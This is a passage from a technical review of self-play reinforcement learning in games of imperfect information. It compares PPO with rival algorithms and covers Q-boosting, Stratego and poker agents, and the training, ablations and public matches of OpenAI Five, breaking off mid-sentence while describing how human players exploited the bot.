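Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not established that policy gradients are better in general. Four of their five games are closely related. In classical 3 × 3 Hex, the first player has a fixed sequence of choices that always wins, so that player doesn't need to randomise. They also tested only one algorithm from each rival family. For fictitious play and double oracle, they used the original neural version, and some of the dozens of variants published since might have done better.

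The tuning could favour either side. The team expected the policy gradient methods to win and gave them a default entropy weight that earlier work on MMD had found to be good. The search would have missed a rival's best settings if they lay more than a factor of eight from its defaults. Early tests also suggested that all the algorithms keep improving after 10 million steps, possibly at different rates. Still, NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and ESCHER had the same number of attempts as PPO and did not beat it on any game. That is enough to reject the old assumption that PPO can't work in games of this kind.

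### Noise that a perfect critic cannot remove

PPO's usual advantage estimator, GAE, may still handicap it. GAE adds up the critic's prediction errors along the sampled game, and Fan and Farina (2026) point out in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that these errors remain even when the critic is perfect. If the next player chooses at random between a good and a bad action, the return will differ from the critic's predicted average whichever action is chosen.

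When one agent learns alone, this noise tends to fade because the policy settles on a single action in each situation. In a game with hidden information, the equilibrium can require random choices, so the noise persists to the end of training.

In a sequential version of matching pennies, player 1 chooses first and player 2 then chooses without seeing the coin. Both choose heads or tails with equal probability, and γ = λ = 1. A perfect critic given player 1's choice predicts 0 both before and after that move, since player 2 is equally likely to match it or not. If player 1 chooses heads, the first prediction error is 0. If player 2 also chooses heads, the second error is 1 − 0 = 1, and GAE adds the two to give player 1's move an advantage of +1. If player 2 chooses tails instead, the estimate is −1. The true advantage is 0 in both cases, so the estimate is entirely noise, with a variance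 of 1. Lowering λ would reduce this variance but make the estimate depend more on the critic.

Fan and Farina's replacement, Q-boosting, uses a critic Q(s, a) that predicts the return from each action separately. The value of a state is then the average of these predictions, weighted by the policy:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a).

The prediction error at each step compares the outcome with the prediction for the action that the player actually took,

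δₜ⁺ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ),

and the advantage estimate is

Âₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) + δₜ⁺ + γλδₜ₊₁⁺ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂⁺ + …

In the example, Q gives player 2's choice of heads a value of +1 for player 1, because it would match player 1's move. The error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if heads comes up and −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0 if tails does. The estimate for player 1's move is therefore 0 either way.

In practice the critic is imperfect, so Q-boosting replaces the noise of sampled actions with the errors in Q. Fan and Farina prove that if these errors are small enough, the Q-boosting estimate has a lower mean squared error than GAE with a perfect critic. In the pennies example, the proof requires every Q value to be within 0.25 of the true value, although the method may also help with larger errors. With λ = 1 and data from the current policy, the gradient estimate is unbiased even if Q is inaccurate.

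The full algorithm, variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO), keeps PPO's clipped objective and adds a penalty that pulls the policy towards uniform play. The policy learns only from new games, but the critic also trains on stored games from the past 64 iterations. The clip range starts at 0.02, a tenth of PPO's usual value, and shrinks along with the learning rate, while the penalty weakens. As with cooperative teams, the clip ranges used in single-agent work would have been much too wide.

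On Liar's Dice and the abrupt versions of the two board games, VRPO's exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of independent PPO, MAPPO, MMD and PPG, for about 5% more computation. Every method had the same number of training games, the same learning rates and five runs. The baselines also did better than in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, so weak baselines do not explain VRPO's advantage. VRPO needs a short list of possible actions at every step because it averages over them. In games with thousands of legal moves, Fan and Farina split each move into several smaller decisions.

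### Dou Dizhu and poker

Exact exploitability can't feasibly be computed for the card games that people play, so the evidence there comes from matches. Dou Dizhu is a popular Chinese game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two others who cooperate without seeing each other's cards. The strongest published program had been PerfectDou, which was trained with MAPPO. Fan and Farina trained VRPO for about as many steps as PerfectDou, which took 55 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Over 100,000 deals, with each side playing both roles, VRPO won an average of 0.152 points per game from PerfectDou, with a standard error of 0.004. A win is worth one or two points before bonuses. VRPO had matched PerfectDou after about 40% of the training steps that PerfectDou had used. But VRPO also had a newer network and optimiser, so better advantage estimates can't account for all of the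 improvement.

No-limit Texas hold'em is harder for PPO because a hand can be worth anything from half a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) to 200 big blinds. In the two-player game, VRPO won an average of 0.033 big blinds per hand over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong program based on CFR. The stated uncertainty is 0.019, more than half the average win, and Fan and Farina do not call the result decisive. They note that their agent did not search during play or choose from a fixed menu of bet sizes, although a rule made the fifth raise in a betting round an all-in.

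The older methods have also had their greatest success in poker. Libratus and DeepStack beat professional players at two-player no-limit hold'em with techniques built on CFR and extra computation during play. Both search through the hands that the players might hold, of which there are only 1,326. ESCHER, the only CFR-based method among the seven algorithms that Rudolph and colleagues compared, learns from sampled play without such a search, so its poor results are not evidence against Libratus.

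### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, which rules out the methods that worked in poker. Two systems have reached a high level through self-play, and only the later one used updates like PPO's.

DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on the largest online Stratego platform. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, DeepNash used R-NaD with an update rule called neural replicator dynamics. R-NaD also pulls the policy towards a reference policy to prevent cycling, but it does not use PPO's clipped probability ratio. DeepMind said that DeepNash's play converges to an equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. Nobody can compute a best response in a game of this size, so the support for that claim comes from theory and from results against people.

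Ataraxos is close to a combination of PPO and MMD. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. They limited the size of updates with PPO's clipped ratio, a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data, a cap on the gradient and a falling learning rate. A second KL penalty pulled the moves towards random play, and an entropy bonus did the same for the arrangements.

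The team regard coordinating the pull with the step size as their main innovation. Both start large and shrink on a schedule, as the condition h < 2a / (1 + a²) also requires. When the pull weakened too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then its play lost its randomness, and it stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. The agent stayed mediocre when the pull weakened too slowly.

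Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that its strategy was fixed and had time between games to look for weaknesses. This makes the result a better test of exploitability than a short match, although 20 games is still a small sample. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

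Training used 16 data-centre graphics processors for a week and cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this was about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost, with a thirtieth as many games. Some of Ataraxos's playing strength came from computation during play as well as from self-play training. Before each move, it guessed at the hidden pieces, played out 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves, and used the results to make one further MMD update for that position alone.

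Agents built with the same approach won all four 50-game series against three former world champions at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. They also beat PerfectDou at Dou Dizhu and set new records in Hanabi. Both Ataraxos and VRPO have beaten PerfectDou, but this does not show which of them is stronger.

### How little is enough

Ataraxos combined several safeguards against cycling, and later work suggests that some may be optional. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game in which two players expand across a grid they can only partly see and try to capture each other's base. They used ordinary PPO with an entropy bonus, without the KL penalty that would have turned it into MMD, and training remained stable. The agent learned from wins and losses alone and always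 played against its current self, with no opponent pool.

After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the game's public ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, in a record that runs slightly past those two months. The first of these opponents did not find a reliable way to beat it in more than 250 games, although an opponent trained specifically against the fixed policy might.

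The version that played on the ladder was not the latest network but a running average of its weights:

average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × current weights.

In direct matches, the network with averaged weights was behind for the first few thousand iterations, while the average still included the weak early networks. From iteration 4,000 it was ahead at every test, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network retains replies to opponents that the current policy no longer meets. Averaging may therefore give some of the benefit of fictitious play with little extra computation. Similarly, in matching pennies, the average strategy over a cycle is close to the equilibrium. But averaging a network's weights differs from averaging policies, and Straka and colleagues leave open why it works.

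In their work on Stratego, Sokota and colleagues found that the way the learning rate fell was crucial. Straka and colleagues disagree in part. In Generals.io, they tried three different pairs of schedules for the learning rate and the entropy bonus, once each, and all three led to similar strength. They suspect that the range of values matters more than the exact shape of the schedule. All three pairs reduced both quantities over time, so the experiment does not contradict the need to reduce them together.

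## How OpenAI Five was trained

Dota 2 poses the difficulties of both teamwork and zero-sum play. OpenAI trained its agent with PPO over ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019, and beat the world champions near the end of that time. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system and test which parts its learning depended on.

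### Dota 2 as a learning problem

Each player controls a character called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. To do this, its heroes must collect gold, buy equipment and win fights. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times per second, or about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical game of chess and 150 in Go.

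A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five received the visible information as about 16,000 numbers, such as each unit's position and health, so it did not have to interpret the screen. It received all of this at once, whereas a human player has to click to see some of it.

The agent picked a basic action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and sometimes also one of 189 units as a target, one of 81 nearby points and a delay of zero to three frames. With up to 30 basic actions, that made 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. Most were impossible at any given moment, but in the games against the champions the average number available ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero. The network produced separate probabilities for each part, so it needed only a few hundred outputs.

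OpenAI also simplified the game. It limited the agent to 17 of the 117 heroes and removed items that let one player control several units. Hand-written scripts bought items, chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, selected which items to keep ready and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. The policy made all other decisions.

### One network for five heroes

The final policy network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Five copies with identical weights controlled the five heroes, and each copy had its own memory. Part of each copy's input identified the hero it controlled.

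Dota 2 shares vision within a team, so the five copies of the network received almost the same observations. The copies also pooled part of their processed input, which let each use the few details that only another copy had received. The heroes were therefore less independent than the agents in IPPO and MAPPO.

The critic was an extra output of the policy's LSTM and received the same information as the policy. In this respect, OpenAI Five was closer to IPPO than to MAPPO. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system from the same period, had a critic that also received information about opposing units hidden from the policy. Berner and colleagues thought such a critic was worth trying in Dota 2.

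### From the game to the gradient

The size of the system changed often during the ten months. A later run called Rerun, which repeated the training from scratch, had a stable set-up that is easier to follow:

1. A pool of 51,200 processors ran the games at about half normal speed, which allowed slightly more than twice as many games at once.
2. At each decision, the processors sent their observations to a pool of 512 graphics processors. These ran the policy on about 60 observations at a time and returned the sampled actions.
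3. After every 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, each game sent its data to a second pool of 512 graphics processors, the optimisers. Each optimiser kept a buffer of 4,096 samples, and each sample held 16 consecutive decisions.
4. For each gradient step, every optimiser drew 120 samples at random from its buffer and calculated a gradient. The system averaged the gradients and updated the network. One batch therefore covered 512 × 120 × 16 = 983,040 time steps, with five heroes in each.
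5. After 32 gradient steps, the optimisers published a new version of the network to a central store called the controller. The machines running the policy checked the store often and switched to the new version.

At its largest, the original run had 1,536 optimisers and batches of 2.9 million time steps.

Unlike standard PPO, OpenAI Five collected data and learned from it at the same time, and it produced a new version of the policy about once a minute. Games ran at half speed, so a 45-minute game took 90 minutes, during which the policy changed about 90 times. Some of the data therefore came from a slightly older policy than the one the optimisers were updating.

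### Choosing opponents

The latest policy played against itself in 80% of the training games and against past versions in the other 20%, so that it would not lose the ability to beat older styles of play.

Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the program picked it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ. After every ten new versions, the program added the current policy to the pool and gave it the highest score already there. When the current policy beat version i, the score changed to

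qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (Npᵢ),

where N is the number of versions in the pool. If the past version won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by pᵢ makes up for how rarely the program picks versions with low scores. If the current policy wins a fraction w of its games against version i, the score falls by an average of pᵢ × w × 0.01 / (Npᵢ) = 0.01w / N for each game against the pool, because pᵢ cancels out. Suppose the pool holds 100 versions that start with equal scores, and the current policy always beats one of them but wins only half its games against another. After 100,000 games against the pool, the weaker version's score has fallen by 10 and the stronger version's by 5, so the program picks the stronger version about 148 (e⁵) times as often.

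While the agent was improving quickly, older versions soon had almost no chance of being chosen as opponents. Later in training, when progress slowed, the program chose from many more of them. Berner and colleagues did not report a run without past opponents, so it is unclear how much the pool of older versions contributed. Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent later did well without such a pool, though in a different game.

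### Rewards and team spirit

A win earned each hero 5 points, but a reward that comes once in 20,000 decisions is a weak training signal. OpenAI therefore added rewards for things players generally consider good. For example, a hero gained 0.006 points per unit of gold and lost 1 point for dying, and the whole team gained between 2.25 and 6 points for destroying an enemy building, depending on the building.

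Both teams can collect gold at the same time, so the program subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's reward to keep the game zero-sum. Heroes also become much more powerful as a game goes on, so late rewards would have dominated training. To prevent this, the program multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, these rewards counted for 0.6³, or about 22%, of their original value.

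A setting called *team spirit*, written τ, controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the others earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and its four teammates receive 0.06 each. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. Full sharing matches the real aim of the game but makes credit assignment harder. OpenAI Five therefore started with τ = 0.3, which gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions, and rose gradually to 1.

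The team also randomised the training games. The heroes' starting strength, speed and gold varied, as did the teams and their items. Roshan, a powerful monster, had anything from no health to full health, because an agent that always lost to it early on would learn never to go near it. In its first announcement of OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) reports that an earlier one-against-one agent could beat other programs but became confused against people, and that it began to beat people after the team randomised the properties of its units.

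### Measuring progress with TrueSkill

OpenAI measured skill without constantly arranging matches against people by using TrueSkill, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On OpenAI's scale, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, and a difference of 8.3 points corresponds to a win rate of about 80%. A hand-written program that could beat beginners had a rating of about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254.

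During training, separate machines rated the agent by playing it against a fixed set of 83 reference agents, mostly its own past versions. They matched it with opponents of similar strength, because a one-sided game gives little information. Each game updated only the new agent's rating. After 750 games, the machines recorded the rating and moved on to the latest version of the agent.

TrueSkill rates an agent with a single number, which works best if skill is transitive. An agent could gain rating points against the reference agents while becoming weak against a style that none of them used. All ratings came from the final version of the game, which put agents trained on earlier versions at a disadvantage.

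### Small tests of single settings

Berner and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the whole run with different settings, so they tested most settings in runs of about a week. These used an eighth of Rerun's batch size, and the main comparisons stopped at a TrueSkill of 175. The team compared how many versions of the network each run needed to reach a given rating. They ran most settings only once, but four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points.

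Some of these tests varied the reward and the entropy bonus, which encourages exploration. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing still reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above the hand-written program, but it learned much more slowly. Up to a TrueSkill of 125, agents learned fastest with a team spirit of 0, but those with a team spirit of 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. An entropy weight of 0.01 worked best. Removing the bonus slowed learning, and a larger weight slowed it more. Rudolph and colleagues found that higher weights worked best in small games, but the weights are hard to compare because the rewards have different scales.

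The heroes had learned to stay together in one part of the map, so the team assigned them to random areas during training and penalised them for leaving. When tested, this randomisation made little difference.

### Why fresh data mattered

The most striking results concerned the age and amount of the data:

| Setting | How the team changed it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Eight times as many machines of each kind | 2.5 times as fast to a TrueSkill of 175 |
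| Age of data | A queue that held data back before it reached the optimisers | Much slower learning when data were about eight versions old |
| Uses of each sample | Fewer machines running games, with the same number of optimisers | About half the speed at two or three uses; TrueSkill stayed below 75 in the most extreme run |

Data eight versions old is 256 gradient steps behind, or a few minutes in a run that lasted months. Early in the project, the machines running the games sent data only after a whole game finished. By then the data could be thousands of gradient steps old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. Sending data every 34 seconds kept its age at around zero to one version.

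To make the optimisers use each sample twice, the team halved the number of machines running games, so the test of sample reuse also reduced the amount of new experience. If such a run takes twice as long to reach a certain rating, it has needed about as much new play as the baseline. The second use of each sample therefore added almost nothing, but did not necessarily do harm. The most extreme run had an eighth as many game machines and used each sample 6.3 times on average. It never matched the hand-written program, so reuse at that level probably did harm. Running fewer games at once also made the data less varied, which may explain part of the effect.

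Even an average of one use per sample was not quite ideal. The optimisers drew samples at random, so if the draws were independent, about 37% of samples were never used and 26% were used at least twice. A run with twice as many game machines reduced the average to 0.57 uses and eventually learned slightly faster than all the others.

Using only fresh data, however, brought no benefit. In another test, the optimisers used only data from the current version of the policy, and each sample at most once. This run learned about as much per version as the normal system, but took nearly three times as long to reach a TrueSkill of 150. PPO could tolerate data that were a minute or two old.

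Increasing the batch size brought a smaller gain than the team had hoped. With eight times as many machines, a run reached the same rating 2.5 times faster, and so used 3.2 times as much computation. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) had given reason to expect a larger gain. It measured the gradient noise scale, which indicates roughly how large a batch can grow before the gains fall off, and found a value of at least 10 million for the five-player game. But Berner and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for each batch size, and the speedup was growing as the agents improved.

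### Is this a problem with PPO or with self-play?

The opponents in all of these Dota tests were also learning, so the tests can't separate the effects of a changing opponent from those of PPO's own need for fresh data. Experiments with a single learner suggest that PPO itself contributes at least partly.

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, trained PPO on 16 single-player video games and deliberately delayed the data. Even a short delay hurt performance. They traced the problem to the old policy in the probability ratio. PPO uses this policy both to correct for data collected by a different policy and as the reference point for clipping.

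Suppose an action had a probability of 0.20 when the agent collected the data, and several updates have since raised it to 0.30. The ratio is then 1.5 before the current update has changed the policy. This is above the usual limit of 1.2, so clipping removes the sample's gradient if the action was good. If the program instead divides by the recent policy's probability, the ratio starts at 1 but no longer corrects for the difference between 0.20 and 0.30.

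The solution is to use a different policy for each purpose:

(π_recent / π_data) × min[ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â], where ρ = π / π_recent.

In the example, the first factor is 1.5 and ρ starts at 1, so the sample has the right weight and still contributes to the update. With this change, performance barely fell until the data were about eight iterations old. Some of the slowdown in Dota 2 may therefore have been avoidable, although nobody has repeated the OpenAI Five tests with the new objective.

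Large batches also help PPO in single-agent settings. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO can stop improving because each update changes the policy too much based on noisy data. Further updates then move the policy back and forth around a good solution. Using more data per update reduced the noise, while making more passes over the same data worsened the problem when clipping was weak. In varied simulated physics tasks, PPO with standard settings stopped improving before ten billion steps, but with more than a million parallel environments it was still improving after a trillion.

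However, several variants of PPO keep data from recent iterations and learn more from each sample, as Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their own analysis suggests that this requires the policies that collected the data to be similar to each other. In reinforcement learning for language models, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that older data slowed early learning.

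OpenAI Five could avoid reusing data because it could generate so much experience, playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 according to OpenAI (2019). Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, later trained PPO on a one-against-one version of the game using only fresh data. They roughly estimate that even an extremely large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same level.

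### Planning over minutes

PPO worked without the new methods, such as splitting a task into smaller goals, that OpenAI's researchers had expected long games to require. Berner and colleagues measured how far ahead the agent looked by its horizon, T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. With a discount factor γ of 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes, and a reward three minutes away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

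To test longer horizons, the team took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with different values of γ. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest tested, which were between six and twelve minutes.

OpenAI Five must have relied mostly on its critic to credit actions for delayed rewards. It used GAE with λ = 0.95, so a prediction error 100 decisions later, or about 13 seconds, had a weight of only about 0.5%. An action that helps the team only after several minutes can therefore receive a useful advantage estimate only if the critic's value estimate soon rises to reflect the team's improved position.

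### Changing the network without starting again

The game's publisher regularly changed the rules during the ten months, and OpenAI kept adding observations and actions. Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the team developed a method it called *surgery*, which converts a trained network into one of a different shape that plays equally well.

The simplest case is adding a new observation. Suppose a unit in the network calculates 2 × health + 1 × gold, and the team wants to add the time until a bonus appears. The new input starts with a weight of 0, so the output stays the same. The weight can still change during training, because its gradient depends on the input and not on the weight's current value.

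New units inside the network get random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0, so at first they do not affect the network's output. If both sets started at 0, neither would receive a gradient and the weights would never change. This method does not work for an LSTM, because its units feed back into themselves. When the team doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, it gave the new weights small random values, as large as possible without visibly reducing the agent's TrueSkill.

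The team performed the same surgery on past opponents as on the current policy, because the opponents would otherwise have become weaker. It then set the learning rate to 0 for several hours, while the optimiser's running averages adjusted and new games filled the system. The team also introduced new actions gradually. For example, heroes can pay to return to life immediately, and a script initially decided when they did. When the team gave the policy full control of this decision all at once, the policy used the action badly, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which everyone misused it.

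The team also used surgery to correct a poor design. A single output had chosen both where to walk and where to place wards, which are objects that reveal part of the map. The agent often dropped its wards in the direction it was walking, so the team split the output into two identical copies that could then learn separately (OpenAI, 2018).

Working out by hand which weights to keep was laborious. In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated this by tracing which inputs affect which weights. When they added 12 new observations per hero, their method transferred 98.68% of the parameters.

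### Rerun

The team performed about twenty major surgeries. To measure their effect, it trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final network, settings and version of the game. Training began on 18 May 2019. Berner and colleagues give the end date as 12 June in their main text and 12 July in an appendix, but only the July date fits their statement that training took two months.

Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five up to its match against the champions. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Both figures cover only the optimisers, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. OpenAI Five's total also excludes any training before the team last restarted from scratch.

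Rerun used a fifth of the original run's computation but won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and was still improving when the team stopped it. Surgery had saved time during development but probably left the agent weaker. Months of training in changing conditions may have reduced the network's ability to learn, an effect Moalla and colleagues later saw in smaller PPO agents. But Rerun also had a simpler schedule of settings and avoided the original run's failed experiments, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

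Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each major surgery would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they add that the team would probably have made fewer changes. Rerun could be efficient only because the first run had already shown which settings worked.

### What went wrong

An appendix called "Bloopers" describes several mistakes and puzzles. In the last days before a public match in August 2018, the team kept changing the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement. The team lost the match and concluded that intuition under time pressure was a bad way to choose settings.

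The team found another problem by accident. The network contained 128 learned numbers left over from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. When a team member replaced them with zeros, the agent won about 55% of its games against the unchanged version. Changing them in random directions always made it worse. PPO had probably missed this improvement because the agent's total reward stayed about the same. That total included extra rewards that made learning faster but didn't measure winning perfectly.

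Bugs in the reward could also go unnoticed. In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI mentions that the version that beat amateur teams had received a large penalty for reaching level 25, an achievement in the game, but had learned to play well anyway.

Rerun showed that the order of changes could matter. One item, the Divine Rapier, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. Once the agents began to buy it, their reward and TrueSkill fell. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, skill kept rising. OpenAI Five had not had this problem, possibly because it received the item only after team spirit had reached 1. Berner and colleagues suggest that when heroes shared less of their rewards, losing such a valuable item made a hero's rewards too variable for the critic to predict.

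### How much of the success was due to PPO?

The same system succeeded in two runs, OpenAI Five and Rerun, so the result was not just luck. Neither run shows that PPO was necessary, because the team never compared it with another algorithm at full scale. Early in the project, the team considered other policy-gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies, and chose PPO because it was the first to make progress.

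OpenAI attributed the success mainly to scale. The biggest change between OpenAI Five's defeats in August 2018 and its victory in April 2019 was that it trained with eight times as much computation. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one, but they played on a version of Dota 2 that only the later one had trained on.

The role of clipping, PPO's main feature, is also unclear. OpenAI Five kept the usual clip range of 0.2 throughout, although Yu, Velu and colleagues later recommended a smaller value for teams. The learning rate fell from 0.00005 to 0.000001, and each gradient step averaged over at least a million time steps for most of the run. The low learning rate and large batches may have kept policy changes small enough that clipping rarely mattered. Berner and colleagues did not report tests of the clip range, and they acknowledge that they chose many other details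 for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests.

The results of the short tests may not hold later in training either. In a week-long run, increasing the number of heroes from 17 to 80 slowed learning by only about 20%. But when the team trained the full-scale agent with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, the new heroes improved too slowly to reach professional level in time, so the team went back to 17.

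## OpenAI Five's results against human players

OpenAI's TrueSkill ratings could miss a weakness that all the agent's past versions shared. Human players could look for such weaknesses, and they began to find them before OpenAI Five existed.

### The one-against-one agent

OpenAI first trained an agent for a one-on-one form of Dota 2, mostly through self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports the agent's results against professionals during one week in August 2017, around the time of The International, the game's annual world championship. The agent beat Arteezy 10–0, Sumail 6–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0. Sumail called it unbeatable, although he won 2–1 against the previous day's version.

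Another professional, Pajkatt, had won a game against the agent earlier that week by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. The agent was generally good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played against an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added early wand purchases to the training games.

It then let visitors at The International try to beat the agent by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

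- **Luring creeps.** Creeps are computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base. A player could get the agent's creeps to chase him as soon as they appeared. He ended up with dozens behind him, and the agent's undefended tower eventually fell.
- **Buying speed.** Two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, made a player faster than the agent at the start, which allowed an early kill. The player then needed only one more kill to win.
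- **Landing early spells.** Very skilled players could kill the agent at the start by hitting it with three to five spells in quick succession.

The third method is closer to outplaying the agent than to tricking it, while the first two exploited situations that self-play had not prepared it for. OpenAI expected to be able to fix each one the same way as the early wand, but recognised that a five-player agent would have to cope with strange situations it had never seen.

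### Matches against teams

Berner and colleagues list the major matches of the five-player agent, including private ones. The table gives the lengths of the games in minutes:

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Internal and audience teams | 15, 21, 24, 32 | None |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 (private) | Team Secret | 17 | 39, 49 |
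| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; Chinese star players | None | 46, 52 |
| October 2018 (private) | Team Lithium | 32, 48, 49 | None |
| January 2019 (private) | SG Esports | 24, 25, 26, 28 | None |
| February 2019 (private) | Alliance | 17, 28, 32 | None |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 21, 38 | None |

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played a public benchmark match against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. It won the first two games, for which OpenAI's program chose its heroes by looking up the network's estimated chance of winning with every possible match-up. After the heroes were chosen, the estimate was 95% for the first game, although human observers thought the teams about even, and 76% for the second.

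For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for OpenAI Five. Before play began, the network estimated a 2.9% chance of winning. OpenAI reports that the estimate later rose to 17%, but OpenAI Five lost. The defeat is weak evidence about how well it played, because the line-up was meant to lose. By the same reasoning, the choice of heroes partly explains the first two wins.

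At The International later that month, a third party supplied the line-ups. OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and then to a group of Chinese stars. The courier rule had also changed. In the benchmark, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, and the steady supply of healing items let the heroes attack almost without pause. The International used the normal rule of one vulnerable courier per team, with which the agent had trained for only six days. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) nevertheless rejects this as the cause of the defeats and calls for more training, bug fixes and fewer scripts. The Wire's *Dota Redux* puts more weight on the couriers, and also on the heroes' tendency to stay together when the large map required them to split up.

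OpenAI Five's early results suggest that it was also weak in long games. Up to August 2018, every win took 32 minutes or less and every loss took at least 36. Some of the wins were short because opponents surrendered, but Berner and colleagues also report that the agent favoured large group fights over gathering resources and could not recover if the other team avoided those fights early on. By October it could win long games too, and it won two against Team Lithium.

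On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Two games are weak evidence, since an agent with an even chance in each would win both a quarter of the time. Its 12 wins in 12 games against four professional teams from October onwards are better evidence, though an agent that won 78% of its games would still have about a 5% chance of winning 12 in a row.

OG were also no longer the strongest team. On his blog, Irpan cites a ranking that put them 11th at the time of the match, but he thought this mattered little because an agent at that level could probably overtake the best teams with more training. In a forum for reinforcement-learning researchers, gwern raised a different doubt, that OG never put the agent far enough behind to show whether it had learned to recover.

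### The Arena

OpenAI then opened the agent to the public from 18 to 21 April, to find out how far people could exploit it or beat it reliably. The network's weights were frozen, so opponents could study an agent that did not change between games. A member of the OpenAI team, nadipity, who answered questions on Reddit during the event, relayed a colleague's explanation that the agent would not learn from these games.

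OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 teams. Its official win rate of 99.4% (7,215 wins) includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Most teams that left were probably losing, so the lower figure slightly understates the agent's strength, but the official one overstates it if any of those teams would have gone on to win.

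Both figures are impressive, but an average is a poor measure of the worst case. Suppose 100 teams play the agent equally often, and 99 of them always lose while one has found a plan that always works. The agent wins 99% of its games, yet it loses every time to anyone who can carry out the plan. The most successful team in the Arena won ten games, or 0.24% of all games played to the end, so even an opponent that never lost would hardly have affected the average.

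The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and went to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Players shared what they learned on Reddit and Discord, and Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Wagamama encouraging them: "They are not learning, but we humans are." After his team's game, players noticed that the agent was bad at handling *split-pushing*, in which a team attacks along several of the map's paths instead of fighting as a group.

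The team with ten wins built its whole plan on this. As ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes it, the plan had several parts:

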